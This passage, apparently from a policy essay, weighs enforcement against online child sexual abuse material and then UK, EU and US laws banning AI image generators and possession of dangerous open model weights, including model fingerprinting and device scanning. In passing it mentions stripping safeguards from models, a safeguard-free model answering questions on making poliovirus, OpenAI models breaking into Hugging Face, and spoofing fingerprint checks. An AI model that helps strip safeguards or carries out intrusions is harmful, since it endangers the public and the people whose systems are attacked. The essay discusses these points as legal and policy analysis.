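Some investigations begin with undercover work or a call from a parent, so not every arrest in the table started with a report. Even if they all had, the American rows would show only one or two arrests for every 100 reports. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that look inconsistent with this, in which between 5 and 7.6 percent of reports sent to the task forces lead to an arrest. At 5 percent, about 45,000 of the 2023 reports would have led to one. Both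 sets of figures could be right if the average arrest resolves three or four reports, which is plausible because one offender can generate hundreds. The estimates, one from congressional testimony and the other from a single officer, may also be too high.

The British referrals figure comes from the National Crime Agency's *Online Harms* (2026). The arrest and safeguarding figures are 12 times the monthly averages of 1,000 arrests and 1,200 children safeguarded in the agency's *Child sexual abuse is increasing in severity, complexity and accessibility*. Arrests used to number 500 to 800 a month, according to Vibe 107.6's *1000 suspected paedophiles being arrested every month*. The arrest figures cover online child sexual abuse in general, including grooming, so the number of people arrested only for possession must be lower.

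In one week of January 2026, British police arrested 252 people, charged 118 and safeguarded 407 children, and courts sentenced 35 people. The National Crime Agency says that "this level of action is taking place every week". At that rate, monthly arrests would be close to the agency's average, but the number of children safeguarded would be nearly 1,800 a month, about 50% above its average. The 35 sentences cannot be used to calculate a conviction rate, because most of those cases began long before that week.

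An older British investigation, Operation Ore, better shows how many arrests end in conviction. It began in 2002 with the names of 7,250 people whose card details appeared in the records of a Texas company that sold access to abuse websites. By the commonly cited count, police had arrested 3,744 people within about five years and courts had convicted 1,451, or 39 percent of those arrested, with hundreds of cases still open. Some of the suspects turned out to be victims of card fraud.

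### The estimate of 840,000

British officials often compare arrests with an estimate that up to 840,000 adults in the UK are a potential danger to children. The 12,000 arrests a year equal about 1.4 percent of that number, so police would need 70 years to arrest everyone in the group, even if nobody joined it.

But officials define the group covered by this estimate differently. The National Crime Agency describes adults "who pose a sexual risk to children", while the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes people "with a sexual interest in children". Many people with that interest may never act on it, and some people who abuse children are not especially attracted to them.

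Neither description is a count of people who possess illegal images, so the estimate cannot be used to work out what share of possessors the police catch. A man with a sexual interest in children may have no illegal files, and some possessors, such as Robyn Williams, have no such interest.

The number is also uncertain. "Up to" means it is the top of a range, and the agency's 2024 assessment put the bottom at 710,000. Nobody can count these people directly, so researchers have to extrapolate from known offenders, who may differ from the rest, or from anonymous surveys, in which some people lie. The comparison still supports the conclusion that arrests alone could reach only a small part of a group anywhere near this size.

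### How officers choose which reports to investigate

For their 2024 study, Grossman and her colleagues at Stanford interviewed 66 people, including police officers, prosecutors, defence lawyers and staff at NCMEC and online companies. They also spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters. Officers told them there were too many reports, and one task-force detective may be responsible for 2,000 a year. But the researchers concluded that the bigger problem was deciding which to investigate.

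Police may receive two indistinguishable reports, each of a person uploading one abuse image. Investigating one may lead nowhere, while investigating the other uncovers a man who is abusing a child. One interviewee compared choosing which reports to investigate with holding up a finger to feel the wind. Some officers look for names they recognise, such as those of registered sex offenders or local teachers.

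Better reports would help with part of this problem. Many companies left out details such as the time zone of an upload, which police need to trace an IP address. Others sent memes that technically count as CSAM but that people share as a joke or in outrage, without ticking the box that identifies them as memes. NCMEC can't open a file that nobody at the company has looked at, so an officer may get a warrant to open it and find only a meme. NCMEC also avoids telling companies in writing what to report, because a court might then treat the companies as agents of the government. An employee of one company told the researchers that it was best to over-report, but then asked them whether that was right.

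Some of this has improved. *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn 2024) notes that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, published a free reporting guide within three months of the study. The REPORT Act also lengthened the storage period, as the study had recommended.

Even so, many reports from 2025 were nearly useless. Only 4 percent of the 111,000 reports from the dating app Grindr included any location information, down from 35 percent the year before. More than 90 percent of xAI's reports were unusable until the company sent them again with more information. NCMEC gave these figures to Senator Chuck Grassley, and they appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. In April 2026 Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together sent 81 percent of the previous year's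 reports. By August, NCMEC had told him that all eight had significantly improved. The committee's summary mostly lists procedural changes, so how many of the 2026 reports police could use will be a better measure of improvement.

European police have similar problems. Germany's federal police received about 205,700 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged that only about half described a crime under German law. Irish police received 4,192 NCMEC reports in 2020 and confirmed that 852 (20 percent) contained CSAM, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. These shares don't measure the scanning software's error rate, because a picture can be illegal in one country and legal in another, and a correct match may not lead police to a suspect.

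Europe also lacks the data to judge the system as a whole. A temporary law lets companies scan private messages, and in 2023 the European Commission reported that the available data were insufficient to decide definitively whether the law was proportionate, partly because member states had sent incomplete figures. In *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), Grimm similarly argues of the American data that nobody can assess the reports' impact without more detailed figures.

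### Counting the children

The number of children safeguarded is the measure closest to what most people want from enforcement, but its definition varies. An officer in one American state told Grossman and colleagues that 3.8 percent of the state's reports in 2022 had led police to rescue a child or contact a victim of sextortion, in which an offender threatens to share sexual images of the child. Indiana's figures work out to about 0.4 percent, but much of the difference is probably because they count only children rescued from ongoing abuse.

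In Britain, "safeguarding" can mean removing a child from an abuser or asking social workers to check on a suspect's own children. A total that combines the two does not show how much abuse the police stopped.

### Whether warnings deter people

Jeremy Prichard, of the University of Tasmania, and his colleagues ran three randomised trials to test whether warnings deter people. They could not lawfully or ethically advertise CSAM, so they set up fake websites offering something else. In two trials the site claimed to have "barely legal" pornography, meaning the performers had only just turned 18. When people tried to visit, the researchers sent some straight to the landing page and showed the others a warning first, then counted how many tried to enter.

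*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022) tested warnings about harm to viewers, harm to victims, police being able to trace visitors, or the material possibly being illegal. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) offered men free pornography if they uploaded a sexual image of a woman, and warned some of them that sharing such images of under-18s is a crime. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* reports a trial that compared threatening messages with messages encouraging people to seek help.

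| Fake website and warnings | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" site; warnings about harm, police or the law | 419 | 73% | 48–62%, depending on the message |
| Site asking for a sexual image of a woman; warnings about the law | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with an animation |
| "Barely legal" site; threats or encouragement to seek help | 474 | About 75% | 35–47%, depending on the message |

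The warnings had large effects for such an inexpensive measure. Depending on the trial and the message, they deterred roughly 15 to 53 of every 100 people who would otherwise have tried to enter. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that reviews crime-prevention programmes, rates the approach "Effective".

However, the participants were looking for pornography that was lawful or that they probably thought was lawful, and people who deliberately seek out abuse images may be harder to deter. The trials also measured only one decision on one website. Messages encouraging people to seek help worked too, so the effect does not depend entirely on fear of punishment. The results are good evidence for putting warnings on search engines and pornography sites, but much weaker evidence that prosecuting possessors deters others. Warnings that material is illegal do still require a law banning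 it, because otherwise they would be false.

The IWF and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that tries to prevent child sexual abuse, tested the idea on people searching for abuse images. In 2022 they launched a chatbot on Pornhub's British site that appeared when someone used a search term associated with CSAM and offered to put them in touch with the charity's helpline. An evaluation by Prichard's colleagues at the University of Tasmania found that the chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times in 18 months and led to about 68 calls or online chats. Searches for CSAM on the site also fell over the period. The fall is encouraging, but the evaluators had no randomised comparison group, so they could not establish how much of it the chatbot caused or how many people searched elsewhere instead.

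### Costs to officers and suspects

The task forces received $39.9 million in federal money in fiscal year 2024, slightly less than the year before. Local agencies also provide much of the staff time. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that extra detectives would not be enough, because each case also needs people to carry out searches, interview witnesses and examine devices. He described six months of work, plus the time to identify victims, "for just one tip". The amount of work each case requires also causes the British queues for examining devices.

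Investigators also have to look at the images. Bourke and Craun studied more than 600 task-force staff, and about a quarter reported high or severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, such as intrusive thoughts and emotional numbness (cited in Ramachandran).

Some suspects kill themselves after the police contact them. In Operation Ore, an estimated 33 did so, or nearly one for every 110 people arrested. Some of them might have been acquitted, and their families suffer whatever a court would have decided. These deaths are a strong reason to give suspects details of a support service on the day of the search and to finish cases quickly. Police should still pursue suspects, because some are abusing children.

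### Possession cases and abuse in progress

The best argument that possession enforcement protects children is that police often cannot find abusers in any other way. A child abused at home may never tell anyone, so a file on the abuser's account may be the only clue. Grossman and colleagues describe a report about a single uploaded image that led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his son for abuse. Another officer told them that many of his unit's big cases had come from reports about single files with the lowest priority rating. In Indiana, police rescued about one child from ongoing abuse for every four people they arrested.

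The best counterargument is that most possession reports do not lead to a child in danger, and investigating them takes time that officers could spend on reports that do. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports in 2025, or one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Many of the rest concern old images of children whom police identified years ago. The Stanford researchers write in Lawfare that officers believe they waste time on reports they should have put aside and overlook others that could reveal ongoing abuse. The problem is getting worse as reports of online enticement increase, because in those cases an adult may be in contact with a child now.

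Both arguments depend on how often police would uncover abuse if they fully investigated ordinary possession reports. Grossman and colleagues say this rate is unknown, although many of their interviewees thought it was more than 5 percent. A group of task forces could estimate it by fully investigating a random sample of low-priority reports. If the rate were 1 percent, police would find about five cases in a sample of 500. That would be enough to rule out a rate as high as 5 percent, and police could then justify giving more of their time to urgent reports.

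## Laws that already prohibit certain AI models

Until 2026, a person in Britain could lawfully keep an AI model trained to produce child sexual abuse material, as long as they had none of the images. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes this an offence by adding section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offence applies to the tool whether or not anyone has used it to make an image, an approach Gullon-Scott calls "legislating upstream".

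The Home Office did not think the old law covered these models, which its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes as "not currently illegal". Prosecutors could perhaps have argued that the old law covered some models as data "capable of conversion" into a photograph, since image generators occasionally reproduce a training picture almost exactly. But in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a copyright case, the High Court held that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store copies of the pictures used to train it.

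### What the British offence covers

The Act defines a "CSA image-generator" as a thing "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation. It is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply one. "CSA images" means indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs and, except in Scotland, prohibited images such as obscene drawings of children. In Scotland, the Act therefore does not cover a model adapted to produce such drawings.

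A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service, so the offence is not limited to model weights. It could cover a list of prompts written to get abuse images out of an ordinary model. A company that runs such a generator on its own website supplies it even if customers never receive the weights.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, the same as for possessing an indecent photograph but half the maximum for making one. Since downloading counts as making, a person who adapts a model to produce thousands of images faces a lower maximum than someone who downloads a single picture. The difference matters less if they have used the model, because prosecutors can charge them over the images too. In England and Wales, a conviction for the model offence puts a person on the sex offenders' register only if they are sentenced to at least 12 months in prison.

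The defendant has to prove any defence. The Act provides several:

- Someone sent him the generator unrequested, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- He did not know, and had no cause to suspect, that the thing was a CSA image-generator. This applies to possession and supply, but not to making or adapting.
- He acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings.
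- He was doing official work for MI5, MI6, GCHQ or Ofcom.

The offence has no general defence of "legitimate reason", unlike the offence of possessing an indecent photograph. But its defence for preventing crime is easier to meet than the matching defence for making an image, because the act need not have been "necessary". A researcher who studies these models to help companies block them has a reasonable argument for this defence even without the official authorisation for testers, while a journalist who downloads a model to show how easy it is to find has a weaker argument.

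Websites that host models have more protection than the people who use them. A host commits no offence by storing a user's upload if it did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or blocks access on finding out. An individual cannot rely on not knowing what a file was if they had cause to suspect it. The Act does not require hosts to check uploads, so a site that never checks them may be safer from prosecution than a careless user.

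The Act also widens a 2015 offence of possessing manuals on abusing children to cover written guidance on creating CSA images. According to the Home Office, the Internet Watch Foundation found guides in 2023 to making these images with a mainstream model and to training new models on abuse images. A legitimate reason is a defence to possessing such a guide, but not to possessing a model the Act bans.

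Neither the generator offence nor the wider offence on manuals was in force in August 2026. Ministers decide when most parts of the Act take effect, and they have brought other provisions into force since then, so these two offences may now be in force. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone with possessing a CSA image-generator. The reported cases involving AI concern the images people made, as Anderegg's did in the United States.

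### Five tests of "made or adapted"

The phrase "made or adapted" was used earlier in the Prevention of Crime Act 1953, which defines an offensive weapon as an article made or adapted for causing injury, or one that the person carrying it intends to use that way. A flick knife is made for injury, and a bottle that someone has broken to use as a weapon is adapted for it. A kitchen knife is neither, so prosecutors have to prove that the person carrying it intended to injure someone with it. Section 46A has no equivalent category for items that qualify only because of their holder's intent.

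An unmodified general model such as Stable Diffusion is therefore not a CSA image-generator. It may be able to produce an illegal picture, but its developers did not make it for that. This is so even if someone downloads it intending to make abuse images, though they commit a different offence once they make one.

The clearest example of a forbidden file is a small add-on trained on abuse images. Training a whole model is expensive, so people often train an add-on, a separate file that stores adjustments to a general model's weights. The add-on cannot produce a picture by itself, but the law prohibits it because it facilitates making one. The Home Office reports that the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage linking to adapted models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. The argument from repeated harm, which barely applies to most models, is strong here because people can use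 these files to make new abuse images of a particular child.

An add-on trained on ordinary photographs of one child is harder to classify. An offender might make one to produce abuse images, and a parent might make one from the same photographs to illustrate a bedtime story. The two files could be identical, yet only the offender's would be illegal. Anyone who later received a copy would need to know who had made it and why to tell whether it was legal.

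A merge combines several models or add-ons into one set of weights. Suppose a weight in a general model is 0.80, and an add-on trained on abuse images would raise it by 0.10. Merging the two with the add-on at half strength gives 0.85, and nobody can tell from that number how it was produced. Someone who included the add-on to make abuse images has adapted the model for that purpose, and the merge is illegal. Someone who combined 20 files from the internet without knowing what one of them was for probably has not, even if the resulting weights are the same. The Act sets no minimum for how much the add-on must contribute. People who download the merge may have no reason to suspect anything, but they would have to prove that.

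Developers may also discover after releasing a model that its training data contained abuse images, as happened with the LAION-5B dataset. The discovery does not change what they made the model for, so the model is still lawful under section 46A. Victims may reasonably object to that, but the alternative would make every copy of a popular model illegal to possess because of a mistake its users had no part in.

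The hardest case is a general model from which someone has removed the safeguards. That person has certainly adapted the model, and it will now produce abuse images more readily. But people also remove safeguards to make lawful pornography, draw violent scenes for a comic, or study how the safeguards work. If the person advertised the model on an abuse forum, a jury could easily infer their purpose. Without evidence of that kind, an investigator could run the model to see what it can produce, but the output would not show why the person removed the safeguards.

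### Whether the wording protects developers

The Home Office states in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. The factsheet does not bind courts, and section 46A does not mention developers. Developers therefore depend on judges reading "made or adapted for use" as a test of a model's purpose rather than its capability.

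Judges will probably decide that a developer commits the offence of making a generator only if he intended it to create prohibited material. The offence has no defence for someone who did not know what he was making, which would be very harsh if a developer could commit it by accident. The Act's testing defence also distinguishes between technology that someone made or adapted to create prohibited material and technology that could create it. Parliament would not have needed both descriptions if they meant the same thing.

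This protects a company that releases a general model better than it protects a hobbyist who fine-tunes one for pornography. The hobbyist may know that some users will make illegal images with his model. Knowing this is different from making the model for that purpose, but a jury might not see much difference if he had ignored repeated complaints. The risk is greater for sexual cartoons, because the test is how old the character looks, not the age its creator intended.

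Prosecutions over indecent photographs need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, but section 46A contains no such requirement. A campaign group could therefore try to bring a private prosecution against a developer, although the Director could take over the case and stop it.

Parliament could have made the protection more certain by following the Fraud Act 2006. Under that Act, someone who makes or supplies an article commits an offence only if he knows it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intends it to be used for fraud. The same wording would have made the Home Office's assurance part of the law, but it would also have made some suppliers harder to convict.

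### Tools for faking intimate images

Section 99 of the same Act, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, creates a separate offence for "nudification" tools, which people use to make fake intimate images of adults. It took effect on 29 June 2026. The offence covers making, adapting, supplying and offering to supply such a tool, but not possessing one, and carries a maximum sentence of three years. The ban followed an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*).

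This offence depends on whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant was making or supplying the tool for that use. A man who sells an unmodified general image model as a way to undress women in images could therefore be guilty. If he sold the same model as a way to make abuse images of children, he would not be supplying a CSA image-generator, because nobody had made or adapted it for that purpose. Prosecutors would have to charge him with encouraging or assisting another crime.

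A developer also has a defence if he proves that he took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. That gives developers a reason to add safeguards and maintain them. Section 46A has no such defence, so a developer could use his safeguards only as evidence of what he made the model for.

The Home Office gave the police guidance on the new offence in October, more than three months after the offence took effect (*Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, 2026).

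### The European prohibition

The EU has put more responsibility on companies that provide AI systems. A new Article 5(1)(bb) of its AI Act has applied since 2 December 2026. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) by INHOPE, a network of hotlines for reporting abuse images, providers may not offer a system specifically intended to generate or manipulate CSAM. They also may not offer a system that lacks adequate safeguards if CSAM is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The article also prohibits intentionally using an AI system to make CSAM.

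Good intentions do not protect a provider under this test. A general model that readily produces abuse images is prohibited if its developer has not added adequate safeguards, even though the same model would be lawful in Britain. A company that releases a version with the safeguards removed has an even weaker case. The test is most uncertain for open-weight models, because users can alter their own copies. If a user can disable a safeguard by changing one setting, a regulator could argue that the change is not a significant modification and that the safeguard was never adequate.

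The AI Act does not punish someone merely for having a model on his computer, and it generally does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Member states have to deal with these people under their own criminal law. The Act also treats a model as a component of an AI system rather than a system in itself, so someone who publishes only a file of weights may be able to argue that the article does not apply to him.

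| | UK: CSA image-generators | UK: intimate-image generators | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(bb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making or supplying | Prohibited | Prohibited | Providers may not offer a prohibited system |
| Possessing | Prohibited | Not covered | Not covered |
| Effect of safeguards | Evidence of the developer's purpose | A defence, if the developer took all reasonable steps | A general system with adequate safeguards is allowed |
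| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | A fine of €35 million or, for a larger company, 7 percent of worldwide turnover |

The EU rule seems better suited to general models, because the developer can test a model before releasing it and a user usually cannot. It does little about an offender who adapts a model at home and trades it privately, which is the problem Parliament had in mind. INHOPE reports that EU negotiators provisionally agreed in June 2026 to update the directive on child sexual abuse, partly to address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce CSAM. The EU must still formally adopt the text, and member states would then have to write it into national law.

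### American proposals

The United States has no federal offence of possessing an AI model. Since January 2026, Texas has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child pornography, but the penalties are civil and the law does not cover possession. "Sole intent" is much narrower than the British test, because a developer could avoid liability by showing that he also meant the model to make lawful pornography.

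The federal proposal that came closest to punishing ordinary users targeted Chinese AI rather than abuse images. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban imports of AI technology developed or produced in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison taken from export-control law. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Other bills would restrict officials rather than the public by keeping DeepSeek's products off government devices.

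Hawley's bill would ban importing a model but not possessing one. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek's weights from a server in China would probably be importing them, while someone who already had a copy would not be. It is less clear whether downloading the same file from an American website would count as importing.

A ban based on where a model comes from avoids the question of what someone made it for, but it raises a problem similar to the one with merges. American companies fine-tune Chinese models and release the results under new names. A court would have to decide how much a company must change a Chinese model before it no longer counts as Chinese technology, and a user who downloaded the new model might not know it was based on a Chinese one.

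## What a wider ban on possessing model weights would require

A wider ban would depend on what a model can do, whereas Britain's new offence depends on what someone made the model for and Hawley's bill depends on where it came from. For example, a government might decide that a general-purpose open-weight model could help an amateur start a pandemic or shut down a power grid, and make it a crime to possess the weights without a licence. The weights would then be contraband, even if most people who had them used them to write software or summarise documents.

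The case for such a ban has five steps:

1. The weights enable grave harm.
2. Punishing people for possessing them would reduce that harm.
3. The authorities can recognise the file.
4. They can find the people who have it.
5. The cost to liberty is acceptable.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, gives one of the clearest public defences of a similar policy in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He calls a general ban on open models "a terrible idea", but he would outlaw dangerous ones that fail a government safety assessment, which he compares to banning guns and child pornography. He does not say whether someone who already had a copy would be committing a crime.

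American bills mostly concern developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Their summary does not mention possession. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed in December 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, would require safety testing and ban the most dangerous systems outright.

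### How dangerous the weights are

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. Once a developer releases weights, it cannot withdraw them, and monitoring how people use them is very hard. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. That is alarming, but the danger depends on whether the answer was correct, whether an amateur could follow it, and whether the amateur could have found it elsewhere.

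In the summer of 2026 many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, published by Microsoft (2026). The signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that defenders need models about as capable as those of attackers. Uren (2026) gives an example in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards hindered the analysis because it involved real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

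The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that defenders need a better model than the attackers, because attackers with the same model can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching. Which side gains more probably depends on the kind of attack. Companies can often repair software within days, but nobody can vaccinate a country that quickly. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for a model that tests have shown to give real help with biological weapons, and weaker for one that is only good at hacking.

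### Whether a possession offence would help

MacCarthy expects a ban to drive dangerous models underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies and users. He also quotes an AI reporter, Tony Peng, who disagrees and says a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them". Amodei makes a similar point about proposals to stop American businesses from using Chinese models. He says the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

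A criminal offence would also apply to those people. It might not deter someone planning mass murder, but it would let the police arrest him before they could prove the plan, as section 58 did with the teenager in Cwmbran. This is the best argument for punishing possession as well as misuse.

Reducing the number of copies would do less good with model weights than it does with abuse images. Each person who possesses an abuse image adds to the harm, so police do some good by stopping even a tenth of them. But a single person misusing a model could start a pandemic. If a ban eliminated 99 percent of 10,000 copies, 100 would remain, and the people who kept them would probably include those most determined to misuse the model.

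A ban would work better against opportunists, such as petty fraudsters and teenage hackers, who may give up if a model is hard to get. But preventing fraud and petty hacking is a much weaker reason than preventing a pandemic for making a widely used file illegal to possess.

### Recognising an altered model

A cryptographic hash identifies the developer's original files almost infallibly, and many people would have exactly those files. But users routinely convert weights to another format, round them to save memory, or fine-tune them, and each of these steps changes the hash. Researchers have therefore developed model fingerprinting, which measures how closely one model resembles another, usually to help developers prove that somebody has copied their work.

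One approach is to compare the weights directly. Suppose three of a model's weights are 0.80, −0.30 and 0.50. After fine-tuning they are 0.82, −0.29 and 0.47, while the corresponding weights in an unrelated model are −0.20, 0.60 and 0.40. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, is 1 for two lists of numbers in identical proportions and usually close to 0 for long, unrelated lists. Here it is 0.999 for the fine-tuned model and −0.19 for the unrelated one.

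Another approach is to give two models the same inputs and compare the numbers each calculates on the way to its answer. This can work even if someone has removed parts of a model, so that its weights no longer line up with the original's. But models trained separately on similar text tend to process it in similar ways, so similar numbers may not mean that one model was copied from the other.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on 56 models from seven families. They counted two models as related if they belonged to the same family, for example because one was a fine-tuned version of the other. Each method reported a match between two models if their similarity was at least 0.5.

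| Method | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | Internal calculations | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal calculations | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | Internal calculations | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | How the calculations change from layer to layer | 100% | 0% |

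Raising the threshold would not eliminate all of REEF's errors. In a separate test, even after the researchers corrected a statistical bias, one model scored higher against an unrelated model (0.685) than against a version of itself (0.674).

TrFP is the researchers' own method. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and TrFP measures how much each layer changes the numbers passing through it, how that change varies between neighbouring layers, and how far the numbers have moved from their starting values. It made no mistakes on 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. But a method that wrongly flags 0.45 percent of unrelated pairs as related would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 672 right. The evidence is weaker still because all the pairs came from the same seven families.

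Comparing weights can provide strong evidence when investigators have both models. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined miqu-1-70b, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, and found that it was almost certainly not trained independently of Meta's Llama-2-70b. If a suspect runs the model behind a website, investigators may only be able to send it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tested that approach on more than 600 models. The method found 80 to 90 percent of the true relationships between models, and 5 to 10 percent of the relationships it reported were false. The largest model tested had four billion weights, far fewer than today's leading open models have.

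A developer can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. *DNF* (2026) reports that the fingerprint always worked on unaltered models and that only three of 10,000 ordinary prompts set off the response. After further fine-tuning, the fingerprint worked 62 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the model and the training data. This method requires the developer's cooperation, and the fingerprint cannot be added to weights that people have already downloaded.

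Courts would also have to guard against false evidence. In *SELF* (2025), researchers made an earlier fingerprinting method rate two unrelated models as 95 percent similar without altering either model. A defendant would need access to the fingerprinting method used in the case and an expert who could check the result.

Even a perfect fingerprint would show only which model a file was derived from, not how dangerous it is. It would still flag a banned model that a company had retrained so that it no longer helped with weapons, and it would miss a model as dangerous as the original that someone had trained from scratch. Legislators could avoid this by defining the offence by what a model can do, but then an ordinary person might be unable to tell whether he was breaking the law. Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence, for example, includes a system that "can easily be modified"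 to match human abilities across many fields, and experts could argue for months over whether a particular file met that test.

### Finding the people who have it

Investigators could look for holders in six main places.

| Source | What it could reveal | Power the authorities would need | Whose lawful activity it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites' download records | Accounts and internet addresses that downloaded the file | In the US, a subpoena for account details and probably a court order for download histories; in the UK, authorisation to obtain communications data | Everyone who downloaded the model before the ban |
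| Cloud providers | Customers who store or run the model | A warrant for one customer's files; a new law for general scanning | Businesses with confidential data and models of their own |
| Network traffic | Connections to a hosting site, and how much data passed | A court order or authorisation for one suspect; much broader powers to monitor everyone | Anyone who uses the site or moves large files |
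| Device scans | Copies on computers and phones | A new law, which in the US would face a serious Fourth Amendment challenge | Everyone whose device the software checks |
| Hardware reporting | Buyers of chips powerful enough to run the model | New regulations or a new law | AI companies, universities, film studios |
| Informants | A particular holder, and perhaps his plans | None to receive a tip; normally a warrant to search | People an informant wrongly accuses, and their colleagues |

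MacCarthy would concentrate on hosting sites and cloud companies. He argues that people would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or servers rented from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run them, and that a US ban can reach both.

Download records are the most useful place to start because they concern a particular file. But they only show that someone downloaded it, probably when it was legal, and a judge would want a reason to think that person still had it. American courts often accept quite old evidence in CSAM cases because collectors tend to keep their images. People who use AI models have less reason to keep them, since a better one may come out within months. American investigators also can't easily use a subpoena to get records from a hosting site in China.

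Cloud companies matter most to enforcement for the largest models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. A cloud company knows who rents its most powerful chips, but it usually has to look inside a customer's storage to learn which model is there. A government order to check every customer's storage would raise the same constitutional problem as an order to scan for CSAM.

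Network records are much weaker evidence. Hosting sites normally encrypt downloads, so an internet provider can see that a customer connected to Hugging Face and how much data they received, but not which file they downloaded. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Downloading that much on a home connection is unusual, but the customer could be restoring a large backup. British law lets ministers, with a judicial commissioner's approval, require internet providers to keep connection records for up to a year. Searching those records for downloads of model weights would also put students who had downloaded large datasets under suspicion.

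Hardware reporting has a recent precedent. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report very large computing clusters, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting threshold was far above what is needed to run a single model. A lower threshold would cover thousands of lawful buyers, and a record of who bought the chips would still not show which models they ran. Hardware reporting would also be of little help to the authorities with models small enough to run on a laptop.

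An informant can describe what a person plans to do with the model, which none of the technical sources would normally reveal. A tip also points to one person instead of exposing thousands. Its main weakness is that informants may be mistaken or have a grudge. For example, a dismissed employee could report an old copy on a server at a business that had used the model lawfully for years.

### A worked example of scanning devices

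Client-side scanning could in principle look for model weights as well as pictures. In a hypothetical case, a government requires software that checks 10 million devices, 10,000 of which hold the banned model. The software detects 90 percent of those 10,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | Software raises an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device holds the model | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
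| Device does not hold it | 9,990 | 9,980,010 | 9,990,000 |

More than half of the roughly 19,000 alarms would be false. If the false-alarm rate were 0.45 percent, which the TrFP results do not rule out, there would be about 45,000 false alarms and only one alarm in six would be correct. Matching exact hashes would nearly eliminate false alarms but miss every altered copy.

A threshold like Apple's 30 matches would not work for weights, because one copy of a model would be enough to break the law. A reviewer can settle an alarm about a picture by looking at it, but an alarm about weights would require someone to examine the model, which could mean seizing the computer or making a company hand over its private work. The number of alarms would be about three-quarters of the backlog of devices that inspectors found in England and Wales in 2022.

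Running TrFP on people's own devices would also be impractical. It takes measurements while the suspect model processes 200 test inputs, and many computers that can store a large model can't run one. Tang and colleagues also assume that the test inputs stay secret, but keeping them secret would be difficult if 10 million devices had copies.

### Costs to people who have harmed nobody

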